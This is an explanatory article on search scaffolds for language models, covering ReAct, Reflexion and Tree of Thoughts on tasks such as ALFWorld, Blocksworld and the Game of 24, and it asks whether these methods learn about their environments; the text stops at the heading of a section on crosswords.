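# Search-augmented language models: ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search, and whether they learn anything about their environments

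## Language models, search and environments: the ideas the rest needs

A search-augmented language model runs inside another program that controls when the model is called, what text it receives and which of its outputs are pursued. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this outer program a harness, and many papers call it a framework. Here it is called a search scaffold. The best-known scaffolds date from 2022 and 2023. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Tree of Thoughts explores several partial solutions, and a family of later methods uses Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling technique from game-playing programs.

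These scaffolds raised scores on puzzles, planning problems and interactive tasks, usually with a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. It is therefore unclear where the gain comes from. The model may already contain some information about how its environment behaves, which the scaffold helps it use, or the scaffold may supply that information itself. Telling these apart requires a few ideas from language modelling and the much older field of automated planning.

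### One token at a time

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output $t_1,\dots,t_K$ after an input $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(t_k \mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

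Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the text usually differs between runs. Most search scaffolds depend on sampling to get many different attempts from one model.

The input text is called the prompt. It can contain an instruction, a question and some worked examples, which are questions with their answers filled in. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how much such examples help GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several, with the same weights in all three conditions. They called this effect in-context learning, and left open whether the examples teach the model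 a new task or only help it recognize one it had already met in training.

Any effect that examples in a prompt have on a language model lasts only for that call. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function without memory that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot keeps track of a conversation only because its software resends the earlier turns with each call.

### One chain, many chains

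In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples by hand. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the example shows that 2 cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. When the example gave only the answer, the model answered a similar question about a cafeteria's apples incorrectly, with 27. When the example included the steps, the model wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

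Two control experiments in the same study help to explain the gain. The model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning in the first, and wrote the reasoning after the answer in the second. In both, it scored about as well as with ordinary prompting. So extra length alone does not help, and the reasoning has to come before the answer, where its tokens can influence it.

One small mistake can spoil a single chain, though. The same team read 50 chains that had ended in a wrong answer and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a minor error such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step. Sampling again might well avoid the error, so self-consistency samples many chains and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question from PaLM, a Google model with 540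 billion weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, but the model had to generate roughly forty times as much text. Such problems are no longer hard for the leading models, and Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, describes performance on them as often near saturation.

Voting can work even when most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and splits its errors among seven wrong answers at 10% each, so the right answer still wins. The guide also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of chains, but this fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30% of chains are right and 40% make the same mistake, sampling more chains makes that mistake more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that can be compared,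 such as numbers. Two good ten-step plans may have almost no steps in common, and Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

Best-of-k also samples k complete answers, but a scorer or a test chooses among them. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the two methods in the same way. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the test never makes a mistake. Then best-of-k succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 97% for p = 0.3 and k = 10.

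Search needs a way to test candidate solutions. Some tasks come with a test, such as an arithmetic puzzle or a program with unit tests, and a method that is allowed to use it during the search has oracle feedback. Most tasks have no such test, and the model's own probabilities are a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM assigned nearly the same length-adjusted probability to all its reasoning chains for a question, right or wrong. Weighting the chains' votes by those probabilities gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, against 74.4% for counting every vote equally.

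Best-of-k is the simplest alternative to tree search. Tree search also uses many model calls on one problem, so it should be compared with independent attempts that use the same number of calls in total.

### Three blocks on a table

Planning researchers describe a problem as a set of situations and the moves between them. Their standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a gripper rearranges blocks. In one example with three blocks, C starts on top of A, and B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

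A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as "C is on A, B is on the table, the hand is empty". An *action* is a move the agent can make. Blocksworld has four: picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it from another block. A *transition* is the change of state that an action causes. The *environment dynamics* are the rules that govern all the transitions. In Blocksworld, the gripper holds one block at a time and cannot take a block that has another on top. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a state or a finished attempt is. Li gives the usual default as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, though some tasks also reward progress toward the goal.

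A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The definition is deliberately loose about what does the predicting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, admit a frozen language model under a suitable prompt, a network that developers trained for the purpose, and an ordinary program. Blocksworld has examples of more than one:

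- *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) prints the rules in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. To unstack x from y, x must be on y, nothing may be on x, and the hand must be empty; afterwards the hand holds x and nothing is on y. Four entries like this, with a program to apply them, make an exact world model.
- *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) puts the same rules into a prompt in plain English. The model then has the rules as text, but nothing forces its output to obey them.
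- Li reproduces an output from a language model in the role of simulator. It reports in prose that the brown block was on the table and is now in the hand, and then lists the new state. This is a world model too, and it can be wrong.

A program with a world model can search for a plan without moving any blocks. Three blocks and one gripper allow 22 states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it. Breadth-first search examines every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. Only two actions are legal at the start, unstacking C and picking up B. There are 2, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 4 new states at distances one through six, and the goal is at distance six: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B. Breadth-first search always finds a shortest plan, but it must first examine every nearer state. Here that is 18 of the 22,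 and the number grows very quickly in larger problems.

Depth-first search follows one line of actions as far as it will go, then backs up to the latest point with an untried alternative. Suppose it begins by picking up B and stacking it on C. That gives the tower B on C on A, where the only legal action is to pick B up again. The search backs up to the start and unstacks C instead. Depth-first search needs little memory, and it can reach the goal after looking at few states if it happens to try the right actions early. Otherwise it may explore many states that don't lead to the goal, and unless the program forbids repeated states, it can pick B up and put it down forever. When there are more blocks, it may also return a longer plan than necessary.

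Both procedures must be able to return to an earlier state, which is possible with a simulated table but, as Li points out, may not be in a robot's surroundings. Both also depend on correct transitions. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) adds a rule to Blocksworld that limits how many stacks the table can hold. With a limit of two, the six-action plan fails at its second step because C has nowhere to go, and no other plan reaches the goal. A search that runs on the old rules will still return the old plan without detecting the error.

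### What "learning about an environment" can mean

The crowded table is a convenient test case because an agent could acquire the two-stack rule in four quite different ways, and people call all of them "learning."

Pretraining, the long initial training on a huge body of text, stores regularities from that text in the model's weights. These presumably include the textbook rules of Blocksworld, since many papers print them. A model that relies on these regularities will predict that C can go on the table, which is wrong here.

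Developers can also train the model further on this environment. They might use records of states, actions and resulting states, as in much of the work that Li and colleagues survey. They might also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. After enough failed attempts to put C down, the two-stack rule would be in the weights and would affect later attempts without any reminder.

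A model can get the rule from its context without any training. The model outputs "put down C", the environment returns an error message, the scaffold adds the message to the prompt, and the next output can take account of it. Van Duijn and colleagues count this as learning but not as training, and they stress that it is short-lived, because the rule is lost when the prompt is gone.

To keep what the model learned in one attempt, the scaffold can save a note ("the table holds two stacks") and paste it into the prompt of the next. Reflexion does this with the model's written comments on its own failures. The knowledge now outlasts the attempt, but it is stored in a file, and if the file is deleted the model knows no more than it did at the start.

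Search by itself does not change a model's weights. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish search from reinforcement learning by how each uses the reward. Reinforcement learning uses it to update the weights, which affects later problems, while search uses it only to guide work on the current problem and then discards it. Developers can train a model on the good solutions that a search finds, but most scaffolds leave out this separate step.

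### Three questions for every method

For each method from ReAct onwards, we can ask what proposes the actions, what supplies the transitions and what scores the results. Li calls these three roles policy, transition model and evaluator. One language model can fill all three under different prompts, so knowing that a system uses a language model is not enough to tell which roles the model fills.

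The question about transitions is the easiest to answer carelessly, because some papers count adding text as a transition. *LLM Reasoners* (2024) breaks reasoning methods into a world model, a reward and a search algorithm, and it lists a world model even for chain of thought. There the state is the list of steps so far, and the transition appends the newest step. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues uses the same convention for much of tree search, where the "environment" is the growing text. Such a transition can never be wrong, and it carries no information about blocks. In practice, according to *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023), chain of thought typically lists moves without describing the blocks after each one, and the plans are often invalid.

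For the three-block problem, the methods so far compare as follows.

| Method | What proposes actions | What supplies transitions | What scores results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Language model | Nothing beyond appended text | Nothing |
| Self-consistency | Language model | Nothing beyond appended text | Majority vote |
| Best-of-k | Language model | Nothing beyond appended text | A scorer or test |
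| Breadth-first search on PDDL rules | Program that lists every legal action | The rules | Goal check |

When a method acts in a real environment, the environment fills the transition column, and *LLM Reasoners* accordingly counts it as the world model.

If the language model supplies the transitions and scores, a higher success rate is evidence about the model, and some of the gain should carry over to environments whose rules nobody has written down. If the surrounding program supplies them, the gain on the benchmark is just as real, but it doesn't extend beyond what the program's rules and checks cover.

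## ReAct: alternating reasoning with actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, lets a language model write commands as well as reasoning, runs each command in an environment, and adds the result to the prompt before the next call. The environment itself therefore supplies the transitions that chain of thought lacks.

At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$, which holds everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy $\pi(a_t\mid c_t)$ picks the next action from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of commands that the environment accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to

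$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ contains every possible piece of text. An action from $\mathcal{A}$ goes to the environment, which changes state and returns an observation, so that $c_{t+1}=(c_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$. A piece of text $\hat a_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It never reaches the environment and brings back no observation, so $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat a_t)$. A thought can help only by changing what the model reads at later steps.

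The scaffold that does this is very small. In the household game described below, the model outputs a line of text. If the line begins with "think:", the scaffold returns "OK." and prompts the model for another line. Otherwise it passes the line to the game. For question answering, thoughts and actions strictly alternate, while in longer tasks the model decides when to write a thought.

Most of the experiments used PaLM-540B, the Google model from the self-consistency study, with its weights frozen. The prompt held between one and six examples, in which a person had written out the thoughts, actions and observations of a solved task. Nothing scores the steps along the way, and the agent follows one line of actions to the end. (A later method, Language Agent Tree Search, adds branching to this loop.)

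### A clean knife

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent types commands such as "open fridge 1" and sees what a place contains only after going there. One of its test games asks for a clean knife on a countertop. The opening text lists the furniture, including six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops and a sink, but not where the knife is. With ReAct, the game went as follows:

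1. The model wrote two thoughts. One broke the goal into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a countertop. The other listed the places where a knife is likely to be and proposed checking them in turn, from cabinet 1.
2. It visited all the cabinets and drawers. Three cabinets contained a bowl, a glass bottle and a mug. The other three and all the drawers were closed, and the model went on without opening any of them.
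3. Countertop 1 had no knife, but countertop 2 did. The model wrote a thought that it now had to take the knife, and took it.
4. A further thought named the next step, which was to go to the sink and clean the knife. The model did both.
5. After one more thought it went to countertop 1 and put the knife down, which completed the task.

The agent did this in sixteen commands and five thoughts. It was lucky that the knife wasn't in a drawer, because it didn't open any.

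The information came from three sources. The knife's location came from the game. The list of likely places to look presumably came from pretraining, since many texts mention knives in kitchens. The rule that an agent must stand at the sink before cleaning anything came from the prompt, where the human-written example for cleaning tasks has someone carry a lettuce to the sink and wash it there.

Yao and colleagues ran the same game with the thoughts deleted from the examples, a baseline they call Act. The model had the knife by its third command, but then went to countertop 1 and tried to clean it there. The game returned "Nothing happens." The message didn't include a reason for the failure. The model tried to pick up a second knife, which also failed, and it repeated this cycle until the run ended. The prompt still included the trip to the sink as an action, so the model had the same information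 about where to clean the knife in both runs. With ReAct, it had also restated the next step just before it was needed.

### The results of 2022

Two of the four benchmarks test knowledge. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, and in FEVER the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The model had three actions: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence that contains a given phrase, and finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak so that the model would have to find the right page by reasoning.

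| Method, with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if ReAct finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

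On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both chain of thought and ordinary prompting. It did better than both on FEVER, where a claim may be wrong in a single detail that the model has to look up. The combinations of ReAct and self-consistency did best, and they needed only three to five sampled chains to match self-consistency with 21. Systems trained for the two tasks scored far higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

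To find out why the two methods fail, the team hand-labelled 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each. The wrong answers divided as follows.

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% |

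Looking things up eliminated hallucination as a cause of failure, but ReAct failed in other ways. After an unhelpful search, the model often could not find a better query. It also got stuck repeating the same thought and action, which Yao and colleagues suspect was due to greedy decoding, since it gives the model no way to break out of a repetition. Even among correct answers, 14% of those from chain-of-thought prompting contained made-up facts or reasoning, compared with 6% of those from ReAct.

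ReAct's advantage was much larger in the two interactive environments. For ALFWorld, the team wrote three examples per task type and made six prompts from ordered pairs of them. ReAct's average success rate on 134 unseen games was 57%, ranging from 48% with the worst prompt to 71% with the best. Acting without thoughts reached 45% with its best prompt, and BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each task type, reached 37%. The 57% average is a better guide to how a new prompt would perform than the commonly quoted 71%, because the 71% comes from the best of six prompts as judged on the same games. With that prompt, a version of GPT-3 reached 78.4%.

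WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. With one example in the prompt, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 requests and acting without reasoning on 30.1%. An agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded on 28.7%, and human experts on 59.6%.

The content of the thoughts mattered too, at least for PaLM. In another ALFWorld experiment, the thoughts could state only the overall goal and the current subgoal, not reason about where things are or whether a step was complete. The best score fell from 71% to 53%. In the knife game, this version wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", then picked up the dirty one and put it on the countertop without washing it.

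These results all came from prompting. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion weights, on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct HotpotQA answer. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods at these sizes, but after fine-tuning it was the best. The 8-billion model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Fine-tuning on bare answers or chains of thought helped much less. Yao and colleagues explain that this is because it teaches the model facts, which it may misremember, while fine-tuning on ReAct teaches it how to look facts up. This is the only experiment in the paper that puts knowledge of how to use an environment into the model's weights.

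### Do the thoughts do the work?

The ReAct paper compares prompts with and without thoughts, but it doesn't show which property of the thoughts helps. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this on ALFWorld with newer models, keeping the original code and changing only the two examples in the prompt. One version gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single thought at the start. A placebo version replaced every thought with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. A third version had no helpful thoughts, and its examples included two commands that fail. Other versions used examples from a different type of task, so a request to clean something came with examples of cooling something.

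The final version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a second GPT-4 model and a baseline without thoughts. The figures below are from this version and show the percentage of games solved.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All guidance first | Placebo thoughts | Failing commands shown | One example from another task | Both from another task |
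|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0314 | not given | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50 | 16.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 60 | 6.6 |

The older GPT-4 solved 23.3% of the games with ReAct, 43.3% with all the guidance given first, and 36.6% with placebo thoughts. The newer GPT-4 did best with no thoughts. From results like these, the team concludes that ReAct's performance comes from neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts.

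That conclusion is too broad for Claude Opus. It did better with the original format than with any other prompt whose examples both matched the task, and placebo thoughts cut its score to 30%, below its score with no thoughts. Some of the differences are also small. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60 games per prompt, so a score near 40% is uncertain by about twelve points either way. Claude Opus succeeded in only four more games with ReAct than with guidance first. But it succeeded in sixteen fewer with placebo thoughts than with ReAct, and GPT-4-0613 succeeded in twenty-six fewer with thoughts than without. Those last two results are hard to attribute to chance, and they point in opposite directions, so whether interleaved thoughts help seems to depend on the model.

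An older result also shows that the content of the thoughts can matter. Yao and colleagues took an ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed, deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another. When the model continued from there, it succeeded. They chose this single game as an illustration, but they did edit the thoughts directly.

Some of the scores measure how well a model copies a format. GPT-4o solved no ALFWorld games with any of the prompts, because it surrounded its commands with justifications that the game could not parse. The Claude models needed an extra instruction to output only the command. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%.

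The final study had almost no successes to compare on WebShop. GPT-4-0613 solved four of 50 requests (8%) without thoughts and two (4%) with ReAct. The team suggests that its random sample of requests had little in common with the example in the prompt. Nobody can rerun the original test to check, because PaLM is no longer in service.

The last column of the table shows the largest effect in the study. When both examples came from another type of task, every model's score fell to single digits or zero. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models retrieve and adapt a similar example instead of reasoning about the task. They point out that the task types share up to 80% of their actions.

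But the failures may also partly reflect missing information about the game. For the GPT models, the prompt contained little more than the two examples and the task, with no list of commands. A model that must clean a knife after reading two examples about cooling food has never seen the command for cleaning. The results with six examples, one from each task type, fit this explanation. GPT-4 scored 23.3%, the same as with ReAct's usual pair, and Claude Opus lost only a few points. With one matching example and one from another task, Claude Opus reached 60%, its highest score, though GPT-3.5-Instruct fell to 17.9%.

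Two smaller tests are better evidence for the team's reading, because their examples contained every command the model needed. In the first, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of moving one object and had to move two, and its success rate dropped from 52% to 9%. In the second, it saw examples of heating an object and putting it somewhere but only had to put an object somewhere, and its success rate dropped from 18% to 0%. A person who understood the game would find the second change trivial. Both tests used the same fairly weak model, so they provide little evidence about stronger ones.

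The synonym test deserves less weight. Verma and colleagues replaced words such as "cabinet" with "cupboard" in the examples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. But their program also changed letters inside other words. In the prompt they print, "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato", so the examples taught a command that the game does not accept.

These experiments suggest that much of ReAct's information about how ALFWorld works is in the human-written examples, which show what commands exist and in what order they succeed. The model guesses where objects are and applies the pattern to new objects, and the game returns the actual results. The model received these results with every prompt in the study, so the study can't show how much the observations contribute.

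### Reflexion: a written lesson for the next attempt

A ReAct agent that fails a game remembers nothing from that attempt when it starts again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory between attempts and divides the work into three roles. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong. The program adds this account to the actor's prompt, resets the environment and lets the actor try again. It keeps only the last one to three accounts to limit the prompt's length.

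On ALFWorld the game signals when a task is complete. An attempt is cut short if the agent repeats the same action with the same response more than three times, or takes more than thirty actions. With GPT-3 as the model, ReAct with Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games over twelve rounds of attempts, counting a game as solved if any attempt succeeded. The comparison agent, which also got fresh attempts but no lessons from earlier ones, stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended about 22 points lower. This control is important because repeated attempts raise the score by themselves, as with best-of-k.

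One example shows what the lessons contain. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2, wrote that it had found the lamp there, and failed to switch it on. The lesson was to find the lamp before the mug next time, and it included the lamp's location on desk 1. On the second attempt the agent went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, and turned on the lamp. The advice about order made no difference, so the useful part was the lamp's location, which applies only to this room because the game restores it exactly as it was.

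A lesson can also be wrong. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, ran a similar method with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on twelve usable ALFWorld tasks. This method solved ten, while ReAct alone solved eight. In one failure, the model looked for a lettuce in a fridge and observed that there was none. After every attempt, it still wrote the lesson that it should have taken the lettuce from the fridge. The method doesn't check lessons against observations.

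The evaluator therefore matters a lot, and in some experiments it had information that a real user would not have. On HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one between attempts, which is called oracle feedback, and ReAct on GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. Its success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The self-written tests passed a wrong program 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and each false pass makes the agent stop too early.

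Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no written reflection it still solved 60%, and with reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already right. With both it solved 68%. To improve, the model seems to need both reflection and a reliable signal of whether its program works.

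On WebShop, Reflexion brought no clear gain over ReAct in 100 requests, and the researchers stopped after four attempts. Their explanation is that the agent's lessons did not lead it to vary its searches enough. Later agents often keep larger stores of experience, but they still work by putting text from one run into the prompt of another.

### From a prompted format to trained tool calls

ReAct's loop is now the usual way to run an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a current agent's harness as code that repeats reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without a person guiding each step. Some recent agents still resemble the 2022 and 2023 designs. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adds Reflexion to a ReAct actor that controls household devices. An evaluator scores the agent after each action, and if the score is zero, a second module writes a new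 plan and adds it to a memory of at most three entries.

The larger change is that developers now train models to output tool calls in a fixed structure, with the name of a tool and its arguments, which software can read directly. The prompt lists the available tools, usually with a short description of each, and the program returns the results as further input. In 2022 a person had to show the model the format in the prompt, and the program had to find a command in the model's reply. The fine-tuning experiment with 3,000 runs was an early, small version of the newer training. A model trained this way should not fail as GPT-4o did in ALFWorld, where it mixed its commands with explanations.

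Training also reduces the need for human-written examples, which supplied much of the information in the ALFWorld prompts. The weights encode general habits of tool use, and the tool descriptions list the available calls. Neither necessarily includes the particular rules of a new environment, such as the need to stand at the sink. An agent may still have to discover such a rule from a failed call, and a message like "Nothing happens" gives it little information.

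## Tree of Thoughts: searching over partial solutions

With chain of thought or ReAct, a model commits to each step as it writes it, so one bad early step usually ruins the attempt. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to keep several partial solutions at once. The program asks the model which of them look promising and drops the others. The idea comes from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who began in the 1950s to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and unlike ReAct it has no outside environment to act in.

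### Four design choices

Anyone applying Tree of Thoughts to a new task must decide how much text counts as one thought. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several different good ones, and big enough for the model to judge whether it helps. Yao and colleagues say a whole book is usually too big and a single token usually too small. In their three tasks, a thought is one equation, one word of a crossword or a short plan for a passage.

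The program can get candidate thoughts from the model in two ways. It can send the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which works well when the possible thoughts are so varied that samples rarely repeat. It can also ask for a list of candidates in one reply, which suits narrow tasks such as arithmetic because the model has its earlier candidates in context and can avoid repeating them. But *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) points out that models asked for alternatives tend to fall back on a few very probable ideas, so a list is often less diverse than independent samples.

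The program prompts the model again to score the resulting states. It can ask about each state separately and get a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "impossible". When states are hard to grade in isolation, such as plans for a story, the program shows the model all the candidates and has it vote for the best. Either way, it can ask several times and combine the answers. Yao and colleagues present this scoring as the new part of the method. Earlier search programs used hand-written scoring rules, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or a trained scorer, as in the Go program AlphaGo.

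The last choice is the search algorithm. In the breadth-first version, the program extends every state it has kept, scores all the results and keeps the best $b$ of them:

$$S'_t=\{[s,z] : s\in S_{t-1},\ z\in G(s)\},\qquad S_t=\text{the } b \text{ highest-scoring states in } S'_t$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the set of states kept at the previous step, $G(s)$ is the set of thoughts the model generates from state $s$, and $[s,z]$ is $s$ with thought $z$ added. This version, which programmers usually call beam search, keeps only $b$ states, so it can discard the only route to the answer, unlike the full breadth-first search on the three-block problem.

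The depth-first version always extends the most promising thought first. When a state's score falls below a threshold, the program prunes that state, abandoning it and everything that would follow from it, and backs up to try the next candidate.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each thought is an equation together with the numbers that remain, so a solution takes three thoughts:

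- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

The program first prompts the model to list possible next steps from the four numbers. The list might include 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 + 9 = 13, the second of which leaves 10, 13 and 13. For each candidate, the program then prompts the model to judge whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the model outputs "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For 10, 13 and 13, the model computed (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, wrote that the numbers were too big, and output "impossible". That is correct, although two failed attempts don't prove it.

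The program collects three such labels for every candidate, because the model's answers vary, and keeps the five best states. It repeats the procedure from each of the five, keeps the five best again, and then does the same for the last equation. "Sure" usually means that the model has found a way to finish, such as adding 5, 5 and 14 to get 24. Once only two numbers remain, scoring a state is nearly the same task as solving it.

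The four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first steps. Only seven of them leave numbers that can still make 24: 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10, the reverse of each of these subtractions, and 9 + 10.

Yao and colleagues tested the method in May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They used 100 relatively hard games, ranked 901 to 1,000 on a website that orders 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them.

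| Method, with GPT-4 | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Ordinary prompting, then up to ten revisions | 27 |
| Best of 100 ordinary answers | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, one state kept | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, five states kept | 74 |

The revisions and the two best-of-100 rows rely on oracle feedback, since a program checked each answer against the rules and counted a game as solved if any attempt was right. Only the model's own labels guided the tree search, and it still did better while generating about as much text as the 100 chains.

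With 100 chains per game, GPT-4 solved 49% of the games. If every chain had a 4% chance on every game, it would have solved 98%. GPT-4 must therefore have had almost no chance on many of the games, and more independent attempts would have helped little on those.

### Where the gain comes from

Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation. In the example, "4 + 9" is enough to lose the game, and the model then writes two more equations that cannot succeed. Best-of-100 starts from scratch each time and may well repeat the same bad opening. The tree uses some of its calls to compare openings, so the program can discard a bad one before the model builds on it.

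Much of the gain doesn't require keeping several states. With $b=1$ the program follows a single path without backtracking, as a chain does, but it picks each step from several candidates that the model has scored. Its success rate was 45%, compared with 4% for the chain. Keeping five states added another 29 points, presumably because the right step is often one of several that the model labels "maybe". Some of the gain over the chain may come from the tree's different prompts, which show the model only the remaining numbers at each step.

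The gain also depends heavily on the model. When GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, both proposed and scored the steps, the same program solved only 19% of the games, even with three worked examples instead of one in the prompt that asks for next steps. It solved 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 scoring, but 31% with the roles reversed. Yao and colleagues conclude that proposing good steps is the harder part of this game.

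The game is small for a search problem. The first step allows 36 operations, the second allows 18 because three numbers form three pairs, and the last allows 6, so there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) built the full trees and counted 3,698 states on average. It also applied a pruning rule from classical planning, which drops a state unless it contains some small combination of features that no earlier state had. On average the rule would remove 88.2% of the states.

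Standard breadth-first search solves all 1,362 games in under two seconds, with no errors, according to planning researcher Michael Katz in VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast accurate and inexpensive*. The earlier approach took about 100,000 calls to GPT-4 for the same games, according to the article. In the method Katz was describing, which grew out of *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes the code for the search instead of taking part in it. Because the game can be solved without a language model, the 74% matters mainly as evidence of what GPT-4 could do when a program managed its attempts.

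### Crosswords

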